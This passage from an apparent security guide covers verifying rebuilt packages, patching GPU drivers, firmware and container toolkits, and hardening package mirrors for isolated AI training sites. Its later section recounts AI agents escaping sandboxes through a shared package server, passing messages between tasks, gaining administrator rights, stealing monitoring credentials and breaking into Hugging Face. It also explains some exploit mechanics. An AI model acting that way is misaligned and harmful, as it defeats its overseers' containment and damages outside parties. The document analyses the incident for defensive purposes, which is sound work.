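Most mismatches have innocent causes. In one case, Solarin and colleagues built a package with version 3.2.6 of the Cython compiler, while its publisher had used 3.2.3. Provenance can also point to the wrong source. An attestation for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing library, listed the commit that started the release process, which then made another commit to update the version number. When Dietrich and White rebuilt the package from the listed commit, they got version 1.5.1.

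Investigating differences takes much longer than running the tools. The experiment by Dietrich and White took about 24 days on one 12-core computer, or just over three minutes per release for both tools together, and its data filled 1.8 terabytes. Solarin and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause of each mismatch they examined by hand.

Suppose a site imports 1,000 PyPI releases a year, with the same share of compiled packages as in the original sample. About 860 would be pure Python. At oss-rebuild's success rates, 360 of those would rebuild to match the published package, 126 would build but not match, and 374 would fail to build. Investigating the 126 mismatches would take 63 to 126 hours a year, which a large developer could manage. But requiring a matching rebuild would block most imports, so rebuilding is better used as an extra check on packages that run with high privileges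 or have access to model weights.

A rebuild does not help if the malicious code is in the public source, or if both builds use the same poisoned dependency. Rebuilding is also difficult for much of the software that controls accelerators. A site can build PyTorch itself, but the GPU version still needs Nvidia's compiler and libraries. Nvidia does not publish the source code of cuDNN or cuBLAS, which together make up about a third of the PyTorch download described earlier.

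For these closed files, staff can compare copies from different distribution channels. Nvidia offers cuDNN as both a Python wheel and a Linux package, so staff can unpack both and compare the digests of the libraries inside. If the digests differ, staff need an explanation from Nvidia, though it may have built the two packages separately. Matching digests make it unlikely that an attacker tampered with only one channel, but they would also match if the attacker had compromised Nvidia's build system before it made either package.

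## Patching GPU drivers, CUDA libraries and firmware

Nvidia does not publish the source code of much of its GPU software, so an isolated site depends on the company for fixes as well as for the original files. These fixes are harder to install than a Python package because several layers of software and firmware have to work together, and updating the lower layers usually means stopping the server.

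| Layer, from the bottom up | What it does | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Board and GPU firmware | Starts the chips and controls their power | The server maker's tested bundle |
| Management controller | Lets administrators control a server remotely, even when it is off | The board it runs on |
| Network adapter firmware | Runs the cards that connect servers | The adapter's driver |
| Kernel driver | Lets Linux use the GPU | The Linux kernel and the GPU model |
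| Fabric manager | Sets up the switch chips that connect GPUs | The GPU driver, usually the exact version |
| Container toolkit | Gives containers access to the GPU | The driver and the container software |
| CUDA libraries | Do the calculations on the GPU | A minimum driver version, and each other |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Runs the training program | The CUDA version it was built for |

The driver and the fabric manager have the strictest version-matching requirement. If staff update only the driver on a server whose eight GPUs communicate through switch chips, the fabric manager normally won't start and CUDA programs stop with error 802 ("system not ready"). Staff should import and install matching versions of both together.

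### CUDA's compatibility rules

Compatibility rules are looser higher in the software stack. Nvidia's *Why CUDA Compatibility* describes three cases, depending on whether the installed driver is newer or older than the CUDA toolkit used to build a program.

**Backward compatibility.** A newer driver runs programs built with an older toolkit, with no extra steps. A site can therefore patch its driver and leave its training containers unchanged.

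**Minor-version compatibility.** A program can use a newer CUDA toolkit than the driver was made for if both belong to the same major version. For example, Nvidia's *CUDA Minor Version Compatibility* (2025) says toolkit 12.9 works with driver 570, which was made for CUDA 12.8. Nvidia's *Minor Version Compatibility* lists the minimum driver as 450 for CUDA 11, 525 for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13.

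This rule has exceptions. A program that uses a new feature may need a newer driver. A program that contains PTX, intermediate code that the driver translates for the GPU at run time, will not work if its PTX came from a newer toolkit than the driver supports. The failure may appear only when the program reaches that code, so a short test can miss it.

**Forward compatibility.** To run a newer major version of the CUDA toolkit on an old driver, a site needs an extra package of driver libraries. According to Nvidia's *Forward Compatibility*, this option is available only on data-centre GPUs, some professional RTX cards and Jetson boards.

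The prebuilt wheels for PyTorch 2.15 need CUDA 13, so a site with driver 535 must either upgrade to 580 or later, or add a forward-compatibility package. The package for CUDA 13.5 supports drivers 535 and 580 but not 570 or 590, which are no longer supported as targets. The package for CUDA 13.4 supports all four. Staff should look up the exact combination in Nvidia's table rather than assume that a higher driver number will work.

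Forward-compatibility packages can also cause failures after a driver upgrade, because old packages do not work with newer drivers. If a container still loads an old package, its programs may fail even though the new driver could run them without it. Nvidia recommends removing these packages during a full upgrade.

ROCm is AMD's equivalent of CUDA. Since ROCm 6.4, AMD has supported combinations of driver and ROCm software released up to a year apart, so a site checks release dates instead of major versions. AMD's Linux GPU driver is open source, so a site can build it from code it has inspected. The GPUs in an eight-GPU AMD server usually connect directly to each other, so the site doesn't have to match the driver to a fabric manager for switch chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own drivers and compilers, and customers mostly rent them from clouds whose operators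 install the firmware.

### Why an isolated site still has to patch

In a forum post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for a financial customer's air-gapped servers asked Nvidia whether patching them was mandatory. The flaw requires local access, so an attacker must already be able to run code on the server. Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (May 2026)* (2026) adds that an ordinary account is enough and that no other user has to do anything.

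Researchers, imported packages and AI agents already run code on the servers, so isolation alone does not protect against this flaw. The same is true of several other serious flaws:

| Flaw | Score out of 10 | Affected versions | What an attacker inside needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | A crafted container image |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.3 | Code running in a container |
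| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | A crafted container image |
| AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | 10.0 | Depends on the server maker | Access to the management network, or control of the server |
| Nvidia Linux driver, CVE-2026-24187 | 8.8 | Before 595.71.05, 580.159.03 or 535.309.01, by branch | An ordinary account or job |

### The container toolkit flaws

The Nvidia Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. A flaw in it can let code escape from a container and take over the host, the server the container runs on.

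The July 2025 flaw, for example, involved hooks, which are helper programs that the toolkit runs on the host with administrator privileges before a container starts. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the toolkit did not restrict environment variables before starting a hook. Programs read these settings when they start, and one of them can name a library to load first. A crafted image could set that variable to make the hook load the attacker's library, which then ran as the host's administrator.

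TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) urged administrators to upgrade even servers that did not face the internet, because a poisoned image could carry the attack. The import gate's signature rule does not help if an approved image is malicious or if researchers can sign their own images.

According to an account reposted in *AWS EKS Security Best Practices*, the fix for the 2024 flaw was incomplete and attackers could bypass it, which led to the second flaw in the table. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists version 1.17.4 as the fix for the second flaw, but that version remained vulnerable if an administrator had turned on a setting that loads CUDA compatibility libraries from the container.

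Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit also stopped adding those compatibility libraries by default to the path where programs look for them, according to GCVE, a public vulnerability database. A container that relied on forward compatibility could therefore stop working after the security update. A test with a container built for the installed driver would not have revealed the problem, so the test set should include the oldest and newest containers still in use.

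The newest version is not always the safest. According to GCVE, the July 2025 flaw affected versions before 1.17.5 in only one mode of operation, but affected versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 more generally. The temporary workaround was to turn off the hook that loads compatibility libraries, which suggests that this forward-compatibility feature widened the exposure.

These flaws also vary in what an attacker can do. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267* describes a companion flaw that allows data tampering or a crash but not control of the host. An attacker could still use it to damage checkpoints stored on the server.

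### Management controllers

A management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's motherboard. It can turn the server on and off, reinstall its operating system and update other firmware. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, the BMC runs outside the operating system's control but has full access to the server's resources.

Several server makers build AMI's MegaRAC firmware into their controllers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a 2025 flaw in MegaRAC let an attacker bypass the login and then take control of the server, alter firmware or permanently disable the motherboard. The attacker could get in over the management network or through the controller's internal link to the server.

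The internal link is especially important at an isolated site because someone could escape from a container, take over the host and then attack its controller without access to the management network. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, demonstrated in 2019 that malicious controller firmware could stay on rented cloud servers and affect later customers.

AMI disclosed the MegaRAC flaw on 11 March 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added it to its list of exploited flaws on 25 June, 106 days later. A site should have patched well before then, but it had to wait for its server maker to adapt AMI's fix.

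Other controllers have serious flaws too. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws in data-centre controller firmware and nine working exploits. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) describes more than 36,000 vulnerable controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. An isolated site does not have that exposure, but an insider on a poorly separated management network could exploit the same flaw.

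Installing one patch may not be enough. In September 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had bypassed a fix for a Supermicro controller. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists another update that month, for the controllers in Nvidia's DGX and HGX systems.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating the whole management network as "Tier-0", the most privileged part of a site, because one compromise there can spread across a cluster. Ordinary training jobs should have no route to it. Staff should turn off the internal link between a server and its controller if they do not need it.

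### The 2026 bulletins

Nvidia's GPU driver bulletin of 19 May 2026 announced fixes for 14 flaws, the worst of which could let an attacker run code, gain privileges or steal data, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24198* lists Nvidia's Tesla data-centre products among those affected by another of the flaws, though coverage often focused on gaming cards.

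Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists the fixed Linux versions as 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. The financial customer's inventory had five driver versions across seven entries, and only three entries, all with driver 580.173.02, were new enough. A fourth had 580.65.06, which is older than 580.159.03 because 65 is less than 159. A script that compares version numbers as text would sort 580.65.06 as the newer version and wrongly mark those servers as patched, so it should compare each part as a whole number.

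Another entry had driver 575.57.08. The list has no fixed version for that branch, so the only remedy is to move to a supported one. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia ended support for the 570 branch and did not include it in the fixes. Before choosing a driver for a long run, a site should check that Nvidia will support the driver's branch until the run ends.

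Nvidia's bulletin also listed some wrong driver versions at first, and GamingOnLinux published the corrections a day later. A team that copied the original table might have imported the wrong file, so someone should check the bulletin again just before the transfer.

Linux distributors can take much longer to package a fix. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-312* (2026) is dated 24 July, 66 days after Nvidia's bulletin, and covers a flaw from the same May update. A site that waits for its distributor should include that delay in its patching deadline.

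Several other 2026 bulletins affect different layers of the stack:

- In February, Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) listed flaws in AMD's EPYC server processors that affect the firmware of four generations of Supermicro boards. A GPU server needs updates for its main processors too.
- In August, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) covered Nvidia's switch systems, Cumulus Linux and NVOS. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) describes one flaw in how Cumulus Linux reads the messages that neighbouring devices use to announce themselves. An attacker who controls a server connected to the switch may be able to send such messages.
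- A week later, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) added Unified Fabric Manager, which administers the network between servers.
- In September, AMD disclosed a flaw in its Linux GPU driver that could crash a server, according to Arghire, in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*. AMD had released the fix for its Instinct accelerators in July, so a site that installed routine updates already had it.

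### From bulletin to working cluster

Staff outside need to know which security bulletins matter, but a list of software versions exported from the isolated environment would be useful to an attacker. Staff can check the bulletins against the import records instead. Sending all the bulletins into the environment and comparing them with the software installed on its servers is safer still.

A typical update then has eight steps:

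1. Staff match each bulletin to the hardware and driver branches in use. They decide who inside could exploit the flaw, and whether the update should skip the seven-day holding period.
2. They download a complete set: the driver, the matching fabric manager, any new container toolkit, the firmware bundle and the release notes. They also include the previous versions if the internal mirror no longer has them.
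3. They verify the vendor's signatures in the staging area and the import gate's signatures inside. For firmware, they use the server maker's bundle, because a generic file may not suit the board.
4. They install the set on a few nodes (individual servers) that cover every hardware model, and test it for speed and numerical agreement.
5. They drain the remaining nodes, which means that the job manager stops assigning work to them and lets current jobs finish or save a checkpoint.
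6. They update the layers in the order the vendor specifies and restart the nodes. Some firmware takes effect only after a full power cut, so an ordinary restart may leave the old version running.
7. They validate each node before it takes jobs again, checking versions, GPU count, connection speeds and a short training run.
8. They keep the old driver and system image ready until the new ones have worked for several weeks.

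The seventh step should not rely on version numbers alone. Tenable warns that its scanner reads the driver's reported version without testing for the flaws. A version check can also pick up the new files on a node's disk while the old driver is still running in memory.

OSG (2026), which supports shared research computing in the United States, advises first updating multi-user systems and systems that run outside code. In an isolated environment, these would be the nodes where researchers and AI agents run their own programs. Nodes that run only signed training containers can follow.

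### Testing speed and numbers

An update that slightly slows training can waste far more GPU time than the update itself takes. A 90-day training run on 8,192 GPUs uses about 17.7 million GPU-hours, so a driver that makes training 2 per cent slower wastes about 354,000 GPU-hours. Testers should therefore measure the speed of a real training job on several nodes, because a test on one node will not reveal a slower network.

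To check whether a new driver changes training results, testers can run the same 200 training steps on the old and new drivers, with the same data and random seed. They should first run the old driver twice to see how much the results normally vary. With deterministic settings and the same container, the results should usually match exactly, but a new driver can still change them because it may translate PTX differently. Testers should explain even a small difference before the update goes further.

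Changing the CUDA libraries at the same time as the driver makes such differences much harder to explain. Nvidia notes that each version of cuDNN needs a certain version of cuBLAS. A site should normally install an urgent driver fix first and leave the libraries for a later update.

A small test will usually miss rare hardware problems. If an update fails on 1 per cent of nodes, a test on eight random nodes has only about an 8 per cent chance of including one of them. Operators therefore need spare nodes even after a successful test.

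### Signed modules, downgrades and attestation

The part of the driver that runs in the Linux kernel is a kernel module. When a server uses Secure Boot, which checks software as the machine starts, Linux normally loads only modules signed with a trusted key. Many driver installers compile the module on each server, so the resulting file lacks the site's signature.

The site can avoid this by compiling the module once for its exact kernel version, signing it and installing the same file everywhere. Each server must already have the matching public key. To add the key, someone often has to confirm it at the server's console during a restart. At two minutes per server, 1,024 servers would take 34 hours, so staff should add the key when they first install the cluster. A kernel update requires a new signed module, even if the driver has not changed.

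Firmware can be difficult or impossible to roll back. To prevent rollback attacks, some devices store a minimum security version and reject anything older. This also stops the site from going back if the new version is faulty. Staff should look for such limits in the release notes, test the firmware on a few nodes for at least several days, and import any recovery image the vendor offers. A few spare boards with the old firmware are useful too.

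Attestation lets operators verify which firmware a GPU is running. The GPU measures its firmware and signs the results with a key built into the chip. A verifier then compares the measurements with reference values from the vendor and checks that the vendor has not revoked the chip's certificate. Many verification tools get both the reference values and the revocation list from the internet.

An isolated site needs to run a local verifier and regularly import signed copies of this information. Each firmware or driver update should include its own reference values. Without them, the updated nodes will fail attestation while the unpatched ones pass. Staff may then be tempted to turn off the check, which would also let a node with malicious firmware pass.

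Attesting only the GPU may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues say memory isolation and code verification in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected area of the main processor. The site therefore also needs reference values for that processor.

### What an update costs

Suppose a cluster has 1,024 nodes with 8 GPUs each, and updating a node takes 45 minutes. Updating every node at once would idle all 8,192 GPUs for those 45 minutes, a loss of 6,144 GPU-hours.

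Patching the nodes in twenty successive batches of about 51 still idles 6,144 GPU-hours in total if the cluster runs many small jobs, because the other nodes keep working. But a single large training job that needs every node has to stop until the last batch is finished. That takes 15 hours and idles 122,880 GPU-hours, twenty times as much.

Using spare nodes to update in batches can lose more GPU time than updating every node at once. Suppose the site has 52 spare nodes and updates those first. It then pauses the job, swaps them for 52 old nodes, restarts the job and repeats the process. If each swap stops the job for ten minutes, the 20 swaps lose about 27,300 GPU-hours. Updating every node at once loses about 7,500, including ten minutes to restart the job.

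For one large job, it is therefore usually best to test the update on a few nodes and then install it on all the others together. The main danger is that the test misses a fault that could stop the whole cluster. The spare nodes are more useful as replacements for any that fail to restart. If 1 per cent of the 1,024 nodes fail, the job needs about ten replacements before it can continue.

### Patching during a training run

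A 45-minute stop is only 0.035 per cent of a 90-day run, so lost computing time is rarely a good reason to leave a serious flaw unpatched. A stronger reason to wait is that the update could slow the run, change its results or stop it altogether. Backward compatibility reduces this risk because the run can keep its existing container and CUDA libraries after a driver update.

The team should save a checkpoint immediately before stopping. If it saves one every hour and stops at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours.

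| Situation | When to patch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users or jobs could take over a server, and no workaround exists | As soon as the update passes its tests, after saving a checkpoint |
| A workaround blocks the attack | At the next planned stop, within days or a few weeks |
| The flaw can only crash a server, or affects a feature nobody uses | At the end of the run, or at a convenient earlier stop |

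Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw that could corrupt data or hang a GPU when someone changes how the GPU is divided between users. A training cluster that never divides its GPUs can wait to fix the flaw, but a research cluster that divides them every day should fix it promptly.

Staff can also use a long unplanned stop to install an update they have already tested. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed node can halt a run lasting several weeks. Staff should still set a deadline for installing the update, because the next stop may be too short.

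Until a flaw is patched, the site can limit which people and programs are able to exploit it. It can move researchers' and agents' jobs off the affected nodes, accept only a short list of container images, and block access to management controllers. For the July 2025 toolkit flaw, it could also turn off the vulnerable hook, after checking that no container needed it for forward compatibility. Staff should test each workaround and give it an expiry date, since without one it may become a permanent substitute for the patch.

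### Signs of a bad update

Some faults produce a clear error, but a slow or inaccurate node can keep running for days.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "Driver/library version mismatch" | The old driver is still running in memory; restart the node |
| CUDA error 803 | The CUDA driver library does not match the installed driver |
| CUDA error 804 | The GPU does not support the forward-compatibility package |
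| CUDA error 802 on a server with switch chips | The fabric manager has not started or has the wrong version |
| "Key was rejected by service" when loading the driver | The kernel module lacks a trusted signature |
| Seven GPUs appear instead of eight | A GPU or its firmware did not restart properly |
| Only updated nodes fail attestation | The new reference values are missing |

One slow node can delay a whole job, because the others wait for it at every training step. Staff should compare step times node by node. If only a few nodes are slow, their connections may have restarted at a lower speed. If all are slower, the new driver is a more likely cause.

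An unexpected change in the training loss, the measure of the model's prediction errors, is more serious. The team should stop the run and repeat the same steps from the last checkpoint on nodes with the old driver. If the change disappears, the update is probably responsible, and the team should discard any checkpoints made since the update. If the change remains, the cause may be the training data or the program.

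A controller that stops responding after a firmware update may be restarting. If it is still unresponsive after the time the vendor states, staff should stop updating the other nodes and try the vendor's recovery procedure on the affected node before cutting its power, because an interrupted update can leave the board unusable.

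## When the transfer service itself is attacked

The mirrors, scanners, update servers and gateways that deliver packages and patches have bugs too, and any file they read from an untrusted source may exploit one. Attackers have good reason to look for these bugs because the machines often have high privileges. A malware scanner may open every file that arrives, and an update server can install software on every computer it manages. Many of these machines can also reach both sides of the boundary, so an attacker who takes one over doesn't need another way across.

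An attack on the transfer service can start inside or outside the isolated environment. Even a training job with no internet access must be able to reach the package server. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used such a server to get out of their sandboxes and then broke into another company.

### How OpenAI's package server became a way out

OpenAI was training and testing research models in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents could still install software from Artifactory, JFrog's package manager, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory worked as a pull-through proxy, fetching packages from the internet.

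Many sandboxes also shared the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI refers to "reader" credentials in its technical report on the incident, but agents could use them to write files without exploiting any flaw. They exchanged information this way with agents working on other tasks. They also exploited several flaws in Artifactory, some previously unknown, to gain higher privileges and reach the internet.

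| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the earliest case OpenAI has found |
| 8 May | An agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy use by agents; staff found the compromise and took the server offline |
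| 6–7 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |

The agents were trying to complete their tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and nobody had told them to attack outside systems. The July tests, which asked agents to exploit software flaws, included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through Artifactory. Tasks that depend on missing files encourage a persistent agent to probe the boundary, so a training site has a security reason to remove them.

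The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

The test environment was a connected research environment, not an air-gapped one, although OpenAI (2026) called it "highly isolated" in its first public statement. The incident is strong evidence against relying on a connected proxy for isolation, but not evidence that air gaps fail. Security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the design, in which every agent could reach a shared component with network access. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness,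 given what it understood about the threat at the time.

### Missed warnings and two rounds of repairs

OpenAI had at least two earlier chances to stop the misuse. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI began to shut the tests down 22 days later, after a new alert.

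The first repairs, on 5 and 6 July, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. Agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server less than 47 hours after it came online.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls the speed of repairs the leading factor in security. It praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the "first security event", but does not specify which event that was. Fast patching helps, but it could not have protected OpenAI from a flaw that neither company knew about. Because the server was connected to the internet, each new flaw was equally useful to the agents.

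OpenAI's second round of repairs began on 19 and 20 July and went much further. OpenAI stopped the tests, rebuilt the compromised cluster, initially blocked all outbound network access, and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also required jobs to run in small virtual machines, which separate them more strongly from the host, and added controls to prevent new internet-facing connections to the cluster.

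OpenAI later replaced live internet access with a cached copy of the web for all frontier models in training. On 20 September, a model still found a way out through a mistake in the DNS configuration. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, according to the company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

### Whether a static mirror would have closed the route

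OpenAI would have closed the route through Artifactory in both May and July if it had kept a fixed set of packages on an internal server and updated it only through a data diode or by disk. The server would have had no outbound connection, so even an agent with full control of it could not have used it to reach the internet. This would have been true even if the agent had exploited a flaw that nobody had discovered yet.

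It would not have closed the other exits. Some jobs could also use a web cache that fetched internet pages under central rules, and on 26 May agents used it to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI's cloud account was another possible exit. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal servers. This may have exposed part of the research infrastructure. If software inside the environment can create a new outside connection, isolation depends on protecting the credentials that control that software.

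A static mirror also would not have stopped agents from attacking other machines on the internal network, or from exchanging information through the server if they still had a credential that allowed writing.

Agents would not have been able to install packages on demand, so one that needed an unlisted package would have had to do without it or wait for an import. Staff can work out most of the packages in advance for a fixed set of tests. Even if each of the 898 tasks needed 30 packages of 20 megabytes with no overlap, the total would be about 540 gigabytes, which takes about seven minutes to cross a 10-gigabit link. Testing those packages for five minutes each would take just under five days with 20 sandboxes.

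Tools that nobody expects an agent to need are harder to plan for. A fixed mirror that lacks them could make a model look less capable than it is, which matters when a test is meant to find the limit of its abilities. A full PyPI mirror would reduce this problem for Python packages, but staff would have to admit most packages untested. OpenAI now seems willing to accept some loss. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live internet access unnecessary for training and most evaluations.

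*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts similarly said ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models that are best at hacking.

### Flaws in other transfer components

JFrog's security page lists 43 Artifactory flaws published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, but only one in the nearly two years before that. The increase is probably due to people and AI models searching harder for flaws, rather than Artifactory becoming less safe. A short list of known flaws is therefore poor evidence that a transfer product is secure.

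The most serious of the 43 flaws could let anyone who could reach a server with default settings gain administrator rights without logging in. JFrog published the fix on 28 August. Five days later, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). An isolated site that uses Artifactory as its internal mirror also needs this fix, because every training job can reach the mirror.

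Malware scanners are open to attack because they read files that attackers can supply. In June 2025, ClamAV's developers fixed a bug in its PDF reader that could let a crafted file crash the scanner or run code on it. The bug affected only installations set to scan files of about 1 gigabyte or more, so a site that raised ClamAV's default size limit to scan one-gigabyte training shards could have made itself vulnerable.

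Update servers have a different weakness: many machines trust them. Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) distributes Microsoft's updates within an organisation, and an isolated site can fill it from disk. In October 2025, Microsoft released an emergency update because its first fix for a WSUS flaw was incomplete. The flaw let anyone who could reach the server run code on it with the highest Windows privileges, and attackers were exploiting it within about a day of the update. Isolation would have kept out attackers on the internet, but not an agent or insider on the same internal network.

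Managed file-transfer products exchange files between organisations, so they are often reachable from the internet. In September 2025, the software company Fortra disclosed a flaw in its GoAnywhere product with the maximum severity score of 10. Attackers had already been using it for about a week. A site that patched on the day of the announcement could already have been breached, so it would also have needed to check for signs of a break-in.

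Tools that check signatures can also have flaws, so they need the same confinement as scanners. Moroney (2026), in *CVE-2026-24117 jfrog-cli*, tracks a flaw in Rekor, Sigstore's signature log, that could let an attacker make the log server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Fedora's extra-packages collection for enterprise Linux included the affected code in JFrog's command-line tool, and the collection's maintainers took 94 days to close the report with a fixed version. A day after the first report, Moroney (2026) opened another about a client for The Update Framework, the specification that protects against rollback and freeze attacks. That flaw could let an attacker influence where the client stored a file.

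### Separating fetching, serving and writing

The machine that fetches packages should stay outside the isolated environment and accept no requests from inside, while the machine that serves them should stay inside and have no route out. An attacker who takes over the fetching machine can offer a malicious package, but it still has to pass the import checks. An attacker who takes over the serving machine cannot use it to reach the internet.

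This separation also lets the serving machine be much simpler. Pip and conda can install from ordinary files on a basic web server that has no user accounts, plug-ins or upload functions. Many of the flaws in JFrog's list involve features like these. Containers usually need a registry program, but staff can run it in read-only mode.

The copy inside should be read-only for everyone except the import process. The storage system should enforce this, because an attacker who controls the serving software can change its settings. Staff should also try to upload a file with an ordinary account instead of trusting the account's label. OpenAI's "reader" credentials show why this test is needed.

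A read-only copy also protects the packages. In July, agents made Artifactory store their own container under a trusted container's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. Storage that the serving machine could not change would have blocked the substitution, and a job that requested the container by its approved digest would have rejected the replacement. JFrog rates the flaw used in this attack as medium severity, but at an AI developer it could have put an attacker's code into other jobs. A site should judge such flaws by what the server delivers as well as by the published score.

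Each job should have its own credential, which expires when the job ends. If 1,000 jobs share a credential, staff can't tell from the server's log which one uploaded a strange file, and revoking the credential interrupts them all. With separate credentials, staff can identify the job and stop it without affecting the others.

Staff must also replace keys after a break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. The site should rebuild the storage from approved files and keep the old storage offline as evidence.

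The transfer service should not be the only way to deliver its own patches, because an attacker who controls it could block or alter them. Staff can carry these patches in on a disc and check the signatures on another machine.

### Disposable scanners and different products

A scanner should run in a virtual machine with no network connection, receive a copy of the files and return a short result in a fixed format, such as a digest followed by "pass", "fail" or "error". Another machine should keep the originals and release only those with a passing result. An attacker who exploits the scanner can still give their own file a false pass, but cannot change the originals or use the scanner to attack the internal network.

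Staff should delete the scanner's virtual machine after each batch and start a new one from a trusted image, so that an intruder loses control of the scanner when the batch ends. Scanning a one-terabyte batch at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. If a new machine takes ten seconds to start, replacing it adds only 1 per cent to that time. The site could also use a new machine for each of the roughly 85 packages in the PyTorch stack, which would add about 14 minutes in total.

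Using different products in series makes a false pass less useful to an attacker, because the file still has to get through the next scanner. The products should not share too much code. The ClamAV release that fixed the PDF bug also fixed a bug in a bundled decompression library, which the library's developers had already fixed in 2018. Two scanners that include the same old library could fail on the same file. Buyers should ask vendors for a software bill of materials and compare the parts that unpack and read files.

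Every extra scanner is another program that a malicious file can attack. If all the scanners run on one machine with write access to the files, adding another may make the site less safe. The site should therefore isolate the scanners it has before adding different ones.

Network controls benefit from the same approach. OpenAI now applies two independent layers, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster, so a mistake in either should not open a route by itself. An Amazon engineer quoted by SC Media argues that these boundaries must be in the infrastructure, where an agent's reasoning cannot override them. The 20 September escape shows that the infrastructure also needs checking.

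### Logs and boundary tests

Staff should keep records of what the outside machine fetched, what crossed the boundary and what the inside server holds. Comparing these records daily can reveal any file that arrived by another route. Calculating every digest for a 300-gigabyte curated mirror takes about five minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. On a static mirror, this check could have exposed the file written on 20 April within a day, 36 days before agents reached the internet through Artifactory. The check is much harder on a pull-through proxy because its contents change whenever someone requests a new package.

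The inside server should send its logs over a one-way link to a separate machine, also inside the environment, so that an intruder on the server cannot delete them. Credentials for the monitoring system should be stored separately from ordinary service credentials, since the agents at OpenAI obtained both kinds together.

Someone also has to act on the alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its monitoring of models' reasoning is false. A similar rule would suit cases where a package server tries to contact the outside. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is a weak guide to how well the monitoring would catch a new one.

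Boundary tests should start from a training job with ordinary access. The job can try to upload a package, look up an outside address, use an administrator function and contact a test server that the site runs on the internet. Every attempt should fail and raise an alarm. Staff should repeat the tests every week and after each configuration change. The tests should also cover the cloud accounts and management networks that can create new connections.

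A few failed attempts do not prove that the boundary is secure. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt server failed, but two days later agents succeeded by exploiting a different flaw. Testers therefore need to look for new routes as well as repeat old attacks.

*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to look for weaknesses. The models found ways to escape from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for separated agents to communicate. OpenAI says they found no internet route that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than saying they found no route at all, and it depends on the monitors working.
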